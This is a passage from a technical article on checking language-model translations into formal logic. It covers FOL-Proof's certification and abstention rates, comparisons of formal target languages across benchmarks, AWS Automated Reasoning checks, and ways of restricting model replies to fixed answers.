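If the model writes Has(y,x) in the first formula, so that the supervisor has the cashier, Z3 finds a situation in which the two differ, and FOL-Proof rejects it. But if the model writes the second formula, FOL-Proof certifies it, even when the speaker meant that each cashier has their own supervisor. A stricter system could certify a formula only when all the readings are equivalent, and ask a question when they aren't.

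The full handbook rule would cause more trouble. FOL-Proof's rules don't cover relative clauses in general, so "who handles cash" might make it abstain. Our formula would probably fail to match anyway, because HandlesCash merges two words into one predicate and Supervises(y,x) replaces "has a supervisor". Somebody would have to write extra rules to make FOL-Proof work with the reasoner's vocabulary. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write such rules for each kind of benchmark, then fixed them before the tests.

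### Accurate but often silent

On formulas written by three small models from 2024, FOL-Proof's verdicts agreed with the benchmarks' reference answers in 99.7% to 100% of cases. Clark and Katz also made small changes to correct formulas, such as removing a negation, and FOL-Proof distinguished every altered formula from its original. For two of the three benchmarks in that test, however, they used only originals that FOL-Proof had already certified, so it had almost no chance of failing on those.

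FOL-Proof's weakness is that it abstained on 22% of the correct reference formulas for ProofWriter, though on none for the other three benchmarks. Abstention matters more when a question depends on many sentences, because a single uncertified premise prevents the whole question from being answered. The table shows how well a reasoner answered questions from the translated sentences. Each cell gives the percentage of all questions it answered correctly, followed by its accuracy on the questions it answered.

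| Formulas used | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, unchecked | 40.7 / 87.2 | 62.7 / 88.9 | 52.7 / 98.8 |
| Certified if available, otherwise unchecked | 79.0 / 88.0 | 92.8 / 96.1 | 87.4 / 100 |
| Certified only | 25.5 / 100 | 70.2 / 100 | 56.7 / 100 |

When the reasoner used only certified formulas, every answer it gave was correct, but it left about three quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered. Some went unanswered because FOL-Proof abstained, and others because the translation was wrong.

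A rejected formula can go back to the model for repair. In a test on 500 rejected translations with up to three attempts each, the model produced a certifiable formula for 4.8% when prompted only to try again. A short diagnosis, such as a wrong quantifier or reversed arguments, raised this to 22.8%. Showing the model the closest readings as complete formulas raised it to 62.6%. The largest gain came from giving the model something to copy, as with the solver messages that contained the answer. In that case, the grammar has already produced a correct formula, and the model only has to choose the reading that fits the context.

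The benchmark sentences are also very simple. A typical one is "If someone is luminous and they admire the otter then they are not placid." Even so, FOL-Proof's rules cover only 4,602 of the 8,049 ProofWriter sentences, and Clark and Katz tested translations only for those. They also built a fourth benchmark with longer sentences, but these come from templates and grammars too. A real reply might be "I think Carla's on the till most Saturdays, unless Ana swaps with her." FOL-Proof would almost certainly abstain, because the sentence contains a belief, a frequency and an exception.

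### Which formal language to ask for

The model's success also depends on which formal language it has to write. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, had seven models translate questions from PrOntoQA and ProofWriter into four formal languages, then used a solver to answer them. On average, 65.3% of the answers were correct with standard first-order logic, 60.4% with the same logic in the notation of a Python library, 53.9% with answer set programming (a language for rules with exceptions), and 45.8% with Pyke, a simpler language of if-then rules.

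The averages hide large differences between models. Llama 8B scored 52.0% with first-order logic and 6.8% with answer set programming, while DeepSeek-R1, when allowed long replies, did best with answer set programming (88.8%). So a designer should test the languages on the model that will write the formulas.

The type of problem also matters. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares first-order logic, logic programming and constraints for Z3 on three sets of questions given to GPT-4.

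| Questions | First-order logic | Logic programming | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 93.6% | 80.6% |
| ProofWriter | 95.5% | 78.8% | 63.8% |
| LogicalDeduction (puzzles about order) | 42.0% | 36.3% | 90.0% |

On the ordering puzzles, only 32% of GPT-4's first-order translations ran. Of those, 89% gave the right answer, so the main difficulty was writing something the prover could process. Constraints suit these puzzles because a statement like "the red book is left of the blue one" becomes a simple comparison of two positions. When GPT-4 first chose a formal language for each question, it answered 96.0% of a mixed set correctly, compared with 79.7% when it used first-order logic for every question.

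Both experiments used older models, and newer ones probably make fewer syntax errors in any language. The model can write in whichever language it handles best, as long as a program can convert that exactly into the language the reasoner uses.

### A deployed system: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that formalises chatbots' replies and checks them against a company's rules. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on financial AI agents, traces its method to *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by Bayless and colleagues (2025). There, language models turn a written policy into rules for a solver, and each rule has a natural-language version alongside the formal one.

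The company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service extracts variables and rules. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave:

(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

An employee tells a chatbot that they work full time and have been with their employer for 18 months, and asks whether they can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. Several language models independently translate the exchange into the facts isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18 and the claim eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A solver then confirms that the claim follows from the facts and the parental leave rule.

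The service compares the models' translations and treats their level of agreement as a measure of confidence. If agreement falls below a threshold set by the company, the service reports the exchange as ambiguous and returns up to two competing interpretations, with situations that show how they differ. A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable results.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because different models often make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn of this problem with their own two judges. If every model misreads a vague phrase in the same way, confidence will still be at its maximum. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors, but its documentation gives no error rate.

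AWS calls the descriptions of variables the most important factor in accurate translation. The description "How long the employee has worked" may fail when someone writes "2 years", but one that asks for complete months and tells the model to convert years is likely to succeed. The service also scores how well the extracted rules cover and match the source document, and links each rule to the sentences behind it so that a person without training in logic can check the rule. In June 2026 AWS added tools for correcting policies, and its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) repeats that the results depend on how well the policy is defined.

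A verdict of "valid" covers only what the variables can express. In one of AWS's examples, a student claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may return "valid". It will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, so a chatbot's developer has to read that list as well as the verdict.

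Each variable is deliberately limited to true or false, a number, or one value from a fixed list. The cash rule would become "if isEmployee and handlesCash, then hasSupervisor", applied to one person at a time. This removes the ambiguity about a single shared supervisor, but the policy can no longer record who supervises whom.

### Restricting the reply

The reasoner can avoid much of this work by controlling the form of the reply. The table shows four formats a model could use to report on Carla, from most to least restricted.

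| Format | Reply | How a program reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | "VERIFIED" | Compares it with the permitted answers |
| Labelled fields | Person: Carla. Task: till. Day: Saturday. | Checks each value against a list |
| Controlled natural language | "Carla handles cash." | Parses it with a grammar |
| Free English | "Carla covers the till on Saturdays." | Needs a model to formalise it |

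Allen and colleagues limit the model to fixed answers when they ask it about facts. Their shorter prompts require the model to end with a line containing only "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY", and the matching prompts use "REFUTED" and "CANNOT REFUTE". Since the reasoner started from a formula such as HandlesCash(carla), it only has to attach the answer to that formula.

Restricting the model to fixed answers prevents translation errors when its reply is turned back into logic, although the model can still misread the question or be wrong about the fact. It also prevents the model from adding information that the question didn't ask for. If Carla handles cash only on Saturdays, neither "VERIFIED" nor "CANNOT VERIFY" conveys that, and the reasoner may store a rule violation that happens on Saturdays as an ordinary fact about the whole week. An optional comment field would help, as long as a person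 reads the comments or the reasoner uses them only to decide what to ask next.

Longer replies can put English sentences in a fixed structure. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), the model answers a logic question with a compact proof tree, in which each claim is an English sentence linked to the statements that support it. The program formalises one step at a time and checks whether the claim follows from its supporting statements. Each translation involves only a few sentences, and an error affects a particular step, so it is easier to find than one in a translation of the whole problem.

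When the reasoner needs information that it has no specific question for, it has to accept free English, but it can then check its interpretation by asking a question with a fixed set of answers. After translating "Carla covers the till on Saturdays", it could use a template to ask "Does Carla handle cash on Saturdays?" and store the fact only if the answer is yes. If a reply has two readings, a question about a concrete case works better than a paraphrase, which may be just as ambiguous. For example, if the model writes that every cashier has a supervisor, the reasoner can ask "Could two cashiers have different supervisors?" A yes rules out the reading in which one person must supervise them all.
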